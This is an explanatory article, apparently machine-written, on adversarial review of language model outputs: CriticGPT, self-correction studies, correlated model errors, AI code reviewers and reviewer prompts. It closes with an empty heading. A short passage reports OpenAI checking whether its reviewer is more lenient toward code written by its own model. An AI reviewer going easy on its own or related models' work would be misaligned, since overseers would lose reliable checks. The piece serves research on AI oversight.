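# Adversarial review of language model outputs: assigning a critic to find hidden assumptions and unverified claims

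## What an adversarial review is

In an adversarial review, a reviewer is assigned to find what is wrong with a finished piece of work. The reviewer may be a person or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The work may be an answer, a report, a program, or a view that a group has agreed on. Ordinary readers want to follow the text, so they tend to fill its gaps without noticing. An adversarial reviewer is told to look for gaps instead, above all unstated premises and unchecked claims.

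### The "/safedir" function

A short piece of code shows both faults. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked 47 programmers to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". Of those who had an AI assistant, 12% wrote a secure version, against 29% of those who had none. (That is four people in each group, and the gap on this task is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for experience. Mostly the numbers show that the task is harder than it looks.)

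*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The paper includes ChatGPT's attempt at the same task, a function that writes out both the requested path and "/safedir" in full and compares the two as text. The function refuses to open the file unless the requested path begins with the characters "/safedir".

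This stops the best-known attack, which uses ".." to get out of the permitted directory, but it doesn't stop every attack. The paths below are made up, and the last column shows the result of a repair explained shortly.

| Requested path | Path written out in full | Really inside? | Prefix test | `commonpath` test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | `/safedir/notes.txt` | yes | opens | opens |
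| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | no | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` | `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` | no | **opens** | refuses |
| `/safedir/link`, a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd` | `/safedir/link` | no | **opens** | **opens** |

`/safedir_backup` is a separate directory beside `/safedir`, and its name starts with the same eight characters. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another file, which can be anywhere on the machine.

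CriticGPT's comment on the line, also reproduced in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), covered both holes. It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, a command that compares paths directory by directory, or "a more robust method". Using `commonpath` after `abspath`, the command ChatGPT used to write out the path, would block access to the neighbouring directory, but the symbolic link would still work. According to the Python documentation's *os.path* chapter, `abspath` only tidies up the text of the path. A different command, `realpath`, follows symbolic links to where they lead.

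The security guide for OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, once included an example of how to prevent path traversal attacks. The example followed symbolic links correctly but then compared prefixes. Kaiser, in *Docs*, a bug report on the guide, showed that with `/home/ad` as the permitted directory, the function approved `../admin/.ssh/id_rsa`. Another contributor ran the same code and got a refusal, and Kaiser explained that a path starting with ".." depends on the directory from which the program is run. The corrected example, in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*, uses `realpath` first and then `commonpath`.

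The mistake is common enough that CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for known flaws, checks for it in Java programs. The CodeQL documentation's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* describes the check. The mistake can also come back after people fix it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an add-on for the Markdown text format that could read files from `docs_internal` even though its settings confined it to `docs`. The entry lists this as a recurrence of a 2023 flaw.

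### Hidden assumptions and unverified claims

A hidden assumption is an unstated premise that an argument needs to reach its conclusion. ChatGPT's function tests whether a file's path begins with "/safedir". Passing this test shows that the file is safe to open only if every path beginning with "/safedir" lies inside "/safedir", and no line of the function states that premise.

An unverified claim is one stated in the text for which nobody has checked adequate evidence, whether or not it is true. In the function's comments, ChatGPT claims that the code gets the absolute path of the file and the directory, and that the prefix test checks that the file is within the safe directory. Both claims are unverified until somebody checks them. The Python documentation confirms the first, but the second is false because `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` passes the test despite being outside the safe directory.

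A reviewer can find unverified claims by underlining every claim in a text and checking each one against a reference book. Hidden assumptions take different work because they aren't written in the text, so the reviewer has to write each one down before anyone can test it. Experts can leave them out too. In their published marking scheme for this task, Perry and colleagues name ".." and symbolic links but not neighbouring directories.

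A hidden assumption can also be true. If no other directory on a machine ever has a name starting with "safedir", the prefix test lets in no neighbouring directory. A useful report of the problem therefore includes the conditions under which it occurs, which is the detail that Kaiser's correspondent was missing.

### Terms and measures

An output is a finished piece of work from a language model, such as an answer, a summary or a program. A consensus is a view that a group has settled on, whether or not anyone has written it down. A finding is one specific problem that a reviewer reports, together with the passage where it occurs. For example, "This line lets in `/safedir_backup`" is a finding, but "The security looks weak" is too vague to be one.

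Two numbers describe how well a reviewer performs. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are correct.

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{\text{errors found}}{\text{errors present}}\qquad\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct findings}}{\text{all findings}}$$

Suppose a report contains 10 errors and a reviewer returns 8 findings. Six of the findings are correct, and each describes a different error. The detection rate is 6/10, or 60%, and the precision is 6/8, or 75%. If two of the correct findings described the same error, the reviewer would have found only 5 errors, so the detection rate would drop to 50%, but the precision would still be 75%.

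Detection rate and precision mean little separately, because a reviewer can get a perfect detection rate by objecting to every sentence, or perfect precision by reporting a single obvious misprint. Which to favour depends on how serious a missed error is and how much effort a wasted check takes. OpenAI said it had accepted a modestly lower detection rate in a code reviewer it deployed so that developers would trust the findings they received.

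Precision is easier to measure than the detection rate, because someone can check the findings one by one. Calculating the detection rate requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows for an ordinary text, so researchers plant known errors in the text. For the CriticGPT paper, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so that raters could later tell whether a critique had caught it.

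Precision also depends on which comments the evaluator chooses to count as correct. CriticGPT made two further comments on the "/safedir" function, one about opening files in read-only mode and one about printing error messages. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the model had overstated how serious these were. Precision on this function is 100% if all three comments count as correct and 33% if the two minor ones are rejected. Their rating form had separate questions for a "fake problem" and a "nitpick", which distinguishes invented faults from trivial ones.

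A false alarm is a finding that reports a problem where there is none. Papers measure false alarms in two ways. The first is the share of findings that are wrong, which equals 100% minus the precision. In the example above, 2 of the 8 findings were wrong, so this share is 25%. The second is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flagged. If the report made 100 claims, 90 of them sound, and the reviewer flagged 2 of those 90, this share is 2/90, or about 2%. Some papers report the first figure and others the second, both under the name "false-positive rate".

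The difference grows when errors are rare. Suppose the same reviewer checks a text with 1,000 claims, of which 10 are errors. At the same rates, the reviewer still finds 6 errors but now also flags 22 of the 990 sound claims, so precision falls from 75% to about 21%. A reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can therefore produce a list of findings that is mostly wrong.

### Red teaming and judge models

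In AI, red teaming usually means trying to make a model misbehave. The tester writes prompts meant to draw out instructions for a weapon, say, or abuse, and succeeds when the model produces them. The target is the model. In an adversarial review the model has already answered, most often to an innocent request, and the target is the answer. A red teamer might try to get ChatGPT to write a program that steals files, whereas the reviewer of the "/safedir" function looks at a program that somebody wanted for good reasons and shows how a thief could use it. (The term is older than AI and some people use it for any group with orders to challenge assumptions. In that broad sense an adversarial review is a kind of red teaming.)

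A judge model is a language model that scores or ranks outputs instead of listing their faults. It might give the function 7 out of 10, or prefer it to another version. This helps someone choose among a thousand answers, but it doesn't show the programmer which line to change. The ability to judge an output can also differ from the ability to find its faults. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, then looked at the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them.

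### Where the assigned critic comes from

The role's popular name, devil's advocate, comes from the Catholic Church, where it referred to the promoter of the faith, an official who had to oppose candidates for sainthood. *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907) describes his duty as writing down every possible argument against the candidate, even ones that seemed slight.

Sources disagree about when the office began. Burtsell's entry in the Catholic Encyclopedia puts the first formal mention of such an officer under Leo X, who reigned from 1513 to 1521, while another entry, *Promotor Fidei*, says Clement XI created the office on 7 April 1708. Molinari's *Devil's Advocate* largely reconciles these dates by explaining that the function existed by Leo X's time, jointly with the post of fiscal advocate, and that Clement separated the two in 1708. Popular accounts often date the office to 1587, under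 Sixtus V, but this is doubtful because Burtsell's sentence mentioning that year reads more naturally as dating the Congregation of Rites, the department that handled these cases.

The Church made objecting this man's assigned duty, so nobody could take it for disloyalty. From 1631, no act in the process was valid unless he or a deputy attended. Molinari credited the office with stopping several promising cases whose supporters could not answer the objections, and with forcing a closer examination of the cases that went through. He said statistics supported this but printed none. John Paul II ended the adversarial role in 1983. Psychologists have since tested whether an assigned objector sways a group as well as a sincere one.

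The Israeli case added a critic who was independent of the authors. Before the war of October 1973, Israel's intelligence service had ample signs of the coming attack but misjudged them. After the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, the service set up a small unit to argue against its own research department's assessments. The unit's head answers to the chief of military intelligence, not the head of the research department, so the analysts being criticized have no authority over their critic. In 2008 the unit's head admitted that its contrary assessments had seldom turned out right. That record would be bad for a forecaster but may be tolerable for a reviewer, if the rare correct assessment matters enough and somebody acts on it. The unit reportedly warned senior decision-makers twice in September 2023, before the Hamas attack of 7 October.

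At least the name "murder board" comes from the Pentagon. NASA credits the practice to Hans Mark, who directed its Ames Research Center from 1969 to 1977. A panel of specialists tries to find technical reasons to reject a proposal before it goes any further. The rules set politeness aside and require members to voice even faint suspicions. The murder board thus added permission to be harsh, which matters when reviewers and authors work together.

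### The steps of a review

If the target is a consensus, someone first has to write it down. After that the work runs as follows.

1. Choose a reviewer who did not produce the work.
2. Tell the reviewer what to attack and what a finding must contain.
3. Write out the hidden assumptions, and see whether the conclusion survives without each one.
4. Check the stated claims against evidence from outside the text.
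5. Have another reviewer try to disprove every finding, and discard the false alarms.
6. Act on what is left, then decide whether another pass is worth the cost.

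## Choosing the reviewer

The reviewer should not be the author, but with language models it isn't obvious what counts as a different reviewer. A model can reread its own answer in the same conversation or in a new one that doesn't include the first. A model from another company is a different program, but training may well have given it the same misconceptions. In practice, the choice depends on how many of the author's mistakes the reviewer would also make, and how much effort or money it would take to reduce that number.

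### The same model in the same session

The simplest way to review an answer is to send the model one more message asking it to check what it wrote. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the model then revises its answer without outside information, such as search or test results.

In 2023, having a model review its own answers looked like a bad idea. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspected that asking the model to reconsider pushed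 it towards one of them.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to researchers who compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop once the model was right. This can't lower accuracy, because the model never revises a correct answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 75.1% without it. A majority vote over nine separate GPT-3.5 answers reached 88.2%, compared with 83.0% when three copies criticised one another for two rounds, which also took nine responses.

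The general claim does not hold for newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on logic puzzles, reasoning problems, expert-level questions and word games. With results pooled across the models, self-correction raised the score on every benchmark. By far the most dependable gains came on puzzles whose solution is a set of true-or-false values satisfying a formula, which are hard to solve but easy to check. On these, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones.

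Revision lowered the same model's scores on tasks where answers are harder to check. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%, a net loss of half a percentage point. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not test long documents or code, which are what most people want reviewed.

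A reviewer also needs less ability than these experiments test, since it only has to detect errors and someone else can correct them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which used older models, measured detection and correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected only 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. These detection rates mean little without the precision. The strongest model in the comparison, which got 94% of the problems right, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. That makes some sense if a strong model's remaining errors are the ones that are hardest for it.

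Part of the trouble is knowledge, because a model that believes something false will probably believe it again on rereading. But part of it comes from the conversation itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example the error was that 1 + 1 makes 3. When the user had written this, the model corrected it and explained addition. When the same words stood in the model's own reply, it simply stopped there. Tsui measured the gap as

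$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

and found an average of 64.5% over 14 open models of the kind that answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. At that level, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message recovers from only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap in the open models, so they evidently had the knowledge to fix it.

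Those errors were planted, though, and many were mistakes the model would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as coming from an outside source. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Relabelling the author therefore helps somewhat, but the models still missed about nine in ten of these natural errors.

Code allows a more direct measure, because tests can show whether a change works. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for real programming problems and rate each fix from 0 to 10. When a model rated its fixes in a new conversation, it scored a fix that passed the tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated them in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated them in a single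 reply. The ratings of failing fixes, which a reviewer is meant to catch, rose the most.

### The same model in a fresh session

A reviewer in a fresh session sees the output but not the exchange that produced it. This needs no second supplier and very little work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) estimates that a review uses around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments developers use to price text), compared with 50,000 or more for a typical session that produces a document.

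Song tested the idea on 30 pieces of work, split evenly between code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, making 150 in all. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces and also reviewed them, under four conditions and three times under each. To combine precision and detection rate into one score, Song used F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{detection rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{detection rate}}$$

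The reviewer in the earlier example, with a precision of 75% and a detection rate of 60%, would get an F1 of 67%. Song's scores were much lower.

| What the reviewer had in front of it | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work only, in a fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| The whole original session | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
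| The whole original session plus a first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but its significance tests used only run 1. It also wrongly stated that the ranking held in every run. Song later rechecked the records and corrected both points. He also dropped one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them.

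A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, both in run 1 and averaged over the three runs (p = 0.004 after correcting for three comparisons), though the two were level in run 3. Its leads over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) and over a fresh reviewer who knew the original request (p = 0.057) were not statistically significant. Both would be significant if the excluded run were included.

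This supports the fairly narrow advice to open a new session for any second review. It doesn't establish that a fresh session beats asking once in the old one. Even the comparison behind this advice is confounded by language, because the fresh sessions reviewed the Korean material in English and the original sessions reviewed it in Korean. It's unclear which side this favours, since the model may reason better in English, but the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors and may have missed correct findings in English.

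Repeating the review in the old session seems to have added noise. Precision was 26.2% for the single review and 21.0% for the second. The absolute figures are sobering whichever condition one prefers, because even the fresh reviewer found about 1.4 of the 5 planted errors in each piece and returned about 3 findings that matched none of them. (Some of those 3 may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted. The scoring would still have counted them as wrong.)

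Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including two serious mismatches between the abstract and the tables. Another, focused on the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries, all of which the earlier reviewer had passed. The first published version still contained the false statement about the three runs and credited Tsui with figures that are not in Tsui's paper. A fresh session removes the conversation history, but the reviewer still has only the knowledge the author had, unless it can look things up.

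### A model of another family

Using a model from a different developer helps with that if the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random.

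These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong. A reviewer's value also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose an author and a reviewer each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 200 wrong. The reviewer objects whenever its answer differs from the author's, so it misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer.

| Assumption | Both wrong | Same wrong answer (missed) | Author's errors exposed | False alarms |
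|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models' errors are unrelated | 40 | 13 | 187 of 200 | 160 |
| They agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong | 40 | 24 | 176 of 200 | 160 |
| They agree on 60%, and the reviewer also fails half the questions the author failed | 100 | 60 | 140 of 200 | 100 |

In the last row, the number of errors that escape rises from 13 to 60, although the reviewer is as accurate as before. The "half" is an assumption, but we should expect some overlap because hard questions are hard for everyone. That row also has fewer false alarms, since more of the reviewer's mistakes fall on questions the author also got wrong. In the extreme case, a reviewer that always repeats the author's answers raises no false alarms and exposes no errors.

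Choosing a reviewer from a different company reduces shared errors less than one might hope. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers on HELM about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the other leaderboard the difference was nearly 7 points, with a further 8 or so if the models had the same underlying architecture. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The regression there predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. So the strongest reviewers, which people most want to use, are also the most likely to repeat a strong author's mistakes.

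A weak reviewer is a poor choice because it will object to correct answers on questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues saw this when they had one model grade the others' answers. The grading model gave too little credit to models more accurate than itself and too much to less accurate ones, especially those from its own company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more recent and more extreme case. When models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. This is a reason not to settle the findings of an adversarial review by majority vote. One reviewer who disagrees and cites the relevant statute may be more useful than fourteen who agree, provided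 that someone checks the statute.

All of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. A reviewer of a report also reads the author's reasoning and can be persuaded by it, which could make shared errors more common. But the reviewer could also notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, which it can't do on a multiple-choice test.

### A model trained to criticise

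A general-purpose model mostly learns to give answers that people like. A developer can instead train one to find faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, did this in 2022, training models to take a question and an answer and write a critique. OpenAI's CriticGPT followed the same plan with larger models and real requests to ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained it like this:

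1. Contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's code and worded each description like a review comment. They had a critic model to hand and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder.
2. The same contractors ranked four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was their own description of the bugs.
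3. OpenAI trained a reward model, a program that predicts how highly a person would rate a given critique.
4. OpenAI then adjusted CriticGPT by reinforcement learning, so that it came to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to judge by. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse on OpenAI's automated tests.

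A long critique catches more bugs than a short one but also invents more, so OpenAI added a search that lets the user pick a balance. The program forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it, tries four continuations, keeps the best two, and repeats the process for four rounds. This gives 28 candidate critiques, and the program selects the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score}+\text{length modifier}\times\text{number of passages quoted}$$

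Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes four. With a modifier of 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so the shorter critique wins. With a modifier of 0.5, they are 3.0 and 3.4, so the longer one wins. Switching between the two settings doesn't require retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which setting was best for their purpose of helping people rate answers.

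Raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. A person had already caught every bug in the natural set, so these were easier for humans to find, which may explain part of the drop. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing in the initial training for a larger model to do as well on planted bugs without the critic training.

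The result that applies most broadly beyond code comes from ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". OpenAI ran CriticGPT on a large number of them, most of which weren't programming tasks. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The problems reported in the other 76% were presumably false or minor. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The 24% is a share of only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, whereas the 6% isn't limited to those, so the gap reflects both CriticGPT's choice of which answers to recheck and its help in finding what is wrong with them. Both are useful to anyone who has a lot of approved work to recheck.

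Training a model as a critic doesn't make it independent of the model it reviews. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same partly trained model, so they had learned the same facts up to that point. The extra training changes what the critic looks for, but it probably does little to help it catch errors about facts that neither model learned.

### People, with and without help

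Human reviewers miss things for other reasons. The contractors in the CriticGPT study reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They thought that some people could surely beat the models.

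Human critiques, however, contained far fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than any model's. This suggests pairing people with models, and OpenAI tried it by giving contractors a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. These pairs wrote more complete critiques than contractors did alone and invented fewer problems than the model did alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model by itself, so the contractors helped mostly by removing bad findings.

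A drawback of the same pattern is that someone who mainly prunes a model's list will miss whatever the model left off it. A person who reads the work before the model's findings is more likely to notice something new, but this is a guess, and OpenAI's contractors did not work in that order.

Pruning can also be slow. Maja Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT and on OpenAI's later code reviewer, said in a talk that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code is right (Trębacz, 2025). More than once, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour of digging that it was correct. A helper who quickly discards a reviewer's findings may therefore discard real ones.

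### Code reviewers in daily use

Since CriticGPT, developers have used models to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program awaiting approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had been built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for this. Their reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, instead of seeing only the changed lines. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for the job improved it further.

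They treat a comment as worth making only if its expected value is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour later, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The comment then saves time on average if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. If the problem is a typo that would waste only two minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly correct.

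OpenAI runs the reviewer on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the program that writes OpenAI's code, so the company monitors whether the reviewer is less strict with its own work. Comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard this as similar effectiveness. The gap is small and could reflect differences in the code or in how authors respond. But both percentages cover only comments the reviewer made, so they don't count errors that Codex makes and the reviewer then misses.

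In one test, as OpenAI reduced the computing available to the reviewer, its detection rate for problems that people had already confirmed fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Reducing computing may therefore hurt most when a model is checking its own work.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a slower and more expensive product. A team of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) looks for bugs in parallel, tries to filter out false alarms and ranks the rest. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews found problems, with an average of 7.5. The reviewer once flagged a single-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they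 wouldn't have caught it.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because findings that engineers ignore or never check also go unmarked. Given the hour Trębacz spent digging, a fair number of findings probably never get a real check.

An independent study found a lower adoption rate. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, with data up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did. This doesn't flatly contradict OpenAI's 52.7%, which counts any change made in response to a comment, on the company's own code,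 by people who built or work alongside the tool. Zhong and colleagues counted only suggested code that ended up in the program, across products from many companies, so their figure excludes cases where a developer agreed there was a bug but fixed it another way. Still, anyone buying a reviewer should expect a result nearer the open-source one until their own records show otherwise.

People and models also commented on different things. More than 95% of the AI comments were about code defects or improvements, while human reviewers also asked what the author intended, requested tests and explained the project's conventions. Asking about intent often reveals a hidden assumption. Between 85% and 87% of the reviews that an AI started ended after its first comment, so there was seldom a conversation that could reveal one.

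Independence gets little attention in these projects. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular projects and counted 39,122 review comments, of which agents wrote 72%. Over a quarter of the human comments were instructions to the agent. In about 18% of all the comments, a person assessed the work or dealt with its approval. Some people will have read the code without commenting, so the comments understate human attention.

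Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team can start to treat a review with no findings as proof that the code is safe. In her talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already beginning to see people rely on the reviewer in this way. The danger is greater if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots, because it will then tend not to comment on the errors the author missed.

### A table for choosing

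The costs below come from the studies and products described above, and will differ for other kinds of work. The last column is a judgement based on that evidence. A team can combine reviewers, for example by sending all work to a fresh session and only the important work to a person.

| Reviewer | Cost | Errors likely to be shared with the author | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | One more message | Nearly all, and the model may overrate its own failures | Answers the model can check against explicit rules |
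| Same model, fresh session | One short session, about 5,000 tokens in Song's estimate | Anything the model doesn't know or wrongly believes | A second pass on routine work |
| Model of another family | A second supplier, who also gets to see the text | Common misconceptions, more so when both models are strong | Important work in which a wrong answer would look plausible |
| Model trained to criticise, or a product built for reviewing | $15–25 and 20 minutes for a pull request with Anthropic's product | The same gaps in knowledge, if it comes from the author's family | Large volumes of code, or reopening work already approved |
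| Person | About 50 minutes for a short piece of code in the CriticGPT study | Fewer of the model's misconceptions, but people have gaps of their own | Questions of purpose and context, and decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Person helped by a model | The person's time, with up to an hour for a single difficult finding | Whatever the model left off its list, if the person only prunes it | Work where missed errors and false alarms are both expensive |

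## Writing the reviewer's instructions

A reviewer's findings depend on how someone words the request and on what else comes with the text. Take this made-up paragraph from a report to a health authority:

> Text-message reminders cut missed appointments at the Northside clinic by 40%, from 200 in January to 150 in June. All twelve clinics in the region should therefore adopt them.

A fall from 200 to 150 is 25%, not 40%. The recommendation also rests on unstated premises, for instance that nothing else changed between January and June. Both counts are unverified until someone checks the clinic's records.

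### Four ways to ask

| Kind of instruction | Specimen |
|---|---|
| General request | "Please review this paragraph and tell me what you think of it." |
| Hostile persona | "You are a merciless examiner who has never passed a report. Tear this paragraph to pieces." |
| Checklist | "Recalculate every percentage. Compare both counts with the attached records. List anything besides the reminders that could explain the fall. Say what the other clinics would need to have in common with Northside." |
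| Order to refute one claim | "The paragraph claims that reminders caused the fall in missed appointments. Look in the attached records for evidence that something else caused it. If you find none, say so." |

A general request for a review takes no preparation and leaves the reviewer free to notice problems that nobody expected. But the review may also include praise, notes on style and an overall verdict, and errors can get lost among these. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes an AI reviewer of scientific papers, reports that the system sometimes recorded a planted error in its working log and then left it out of the finished review.

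The hostile persona should at least discourage empty praise, but it doesn't indicate where to look. A harsh reviewer is no more likely than a polite one to check a calculation such as 50 divided by 200.

A checklist gives the reviewer steps that would expose an error. Its author has to guess which errors are likely, and the reviewer may not look beyond the list. Vague items also help less than specific ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a follow-up to his study of fresh sessions, Song (2026) gave every reviewer five broad questions, including whether anything was missing. The four reviewers whose results he broke down by type of error found 35% to 58% of the planted factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the planted omissions. Omissions may be harder to find, but the question also doesn't specify what should be there.

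Telling the reviewer to refute one claim works well when the text's conclusion depends on that claim, because the reviewer puts all its effort there. But a reviewer focused on what caused the fall may fail to check the 40% figure. It may also produce a bad refutation because it was told to produce one, so the sample instruction ends by letting it report that it found no good refutation.

Nobody seems to have tested all four on the same texts. The best evidence compares a general request with a checklist.

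### The manuscript audit

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper. For example, the abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results gave 2.25. Two models reviewed the papers with an ordinary review prompt, and again with one sentence added. The added sentence was an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and make sure references to figures and tables matched their content.

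Detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%, a large gain for one sentence, although the models still missed 78% of the errors. Under the ordinary prompt, one model had caught only about 1% of the altered numbers when it had just the text, even though comparing two numbers takes no expertise. Reviewers evidently miss some errors that they could find but don't look for unless asked.

The result probably overstates how much checklists help in general, because the extra sentence described much the same kinds of mismatch that Alharbi had planted. Someone reviewing a real report doesn't know in advance what is wrong with it. The audit also measured detection but not false alarms, so the models may have become more careful or may just have flagged more problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that a structured prompt raised the share of false findings for some reviewers and lowered it for others.

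Anyone can download the two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi calls them frontier models among those publicly available, but newer models had overtaken both by the 2026 audit. A stronger model would probably find more under either prompt, but the extra sentence might help it less if it already makes these comparisons without being told.

Pixtral-Large also proposed the planted errors and judged whether each review had caught them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its verdicts and agreed with 92.1% of them.

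### Naming a number

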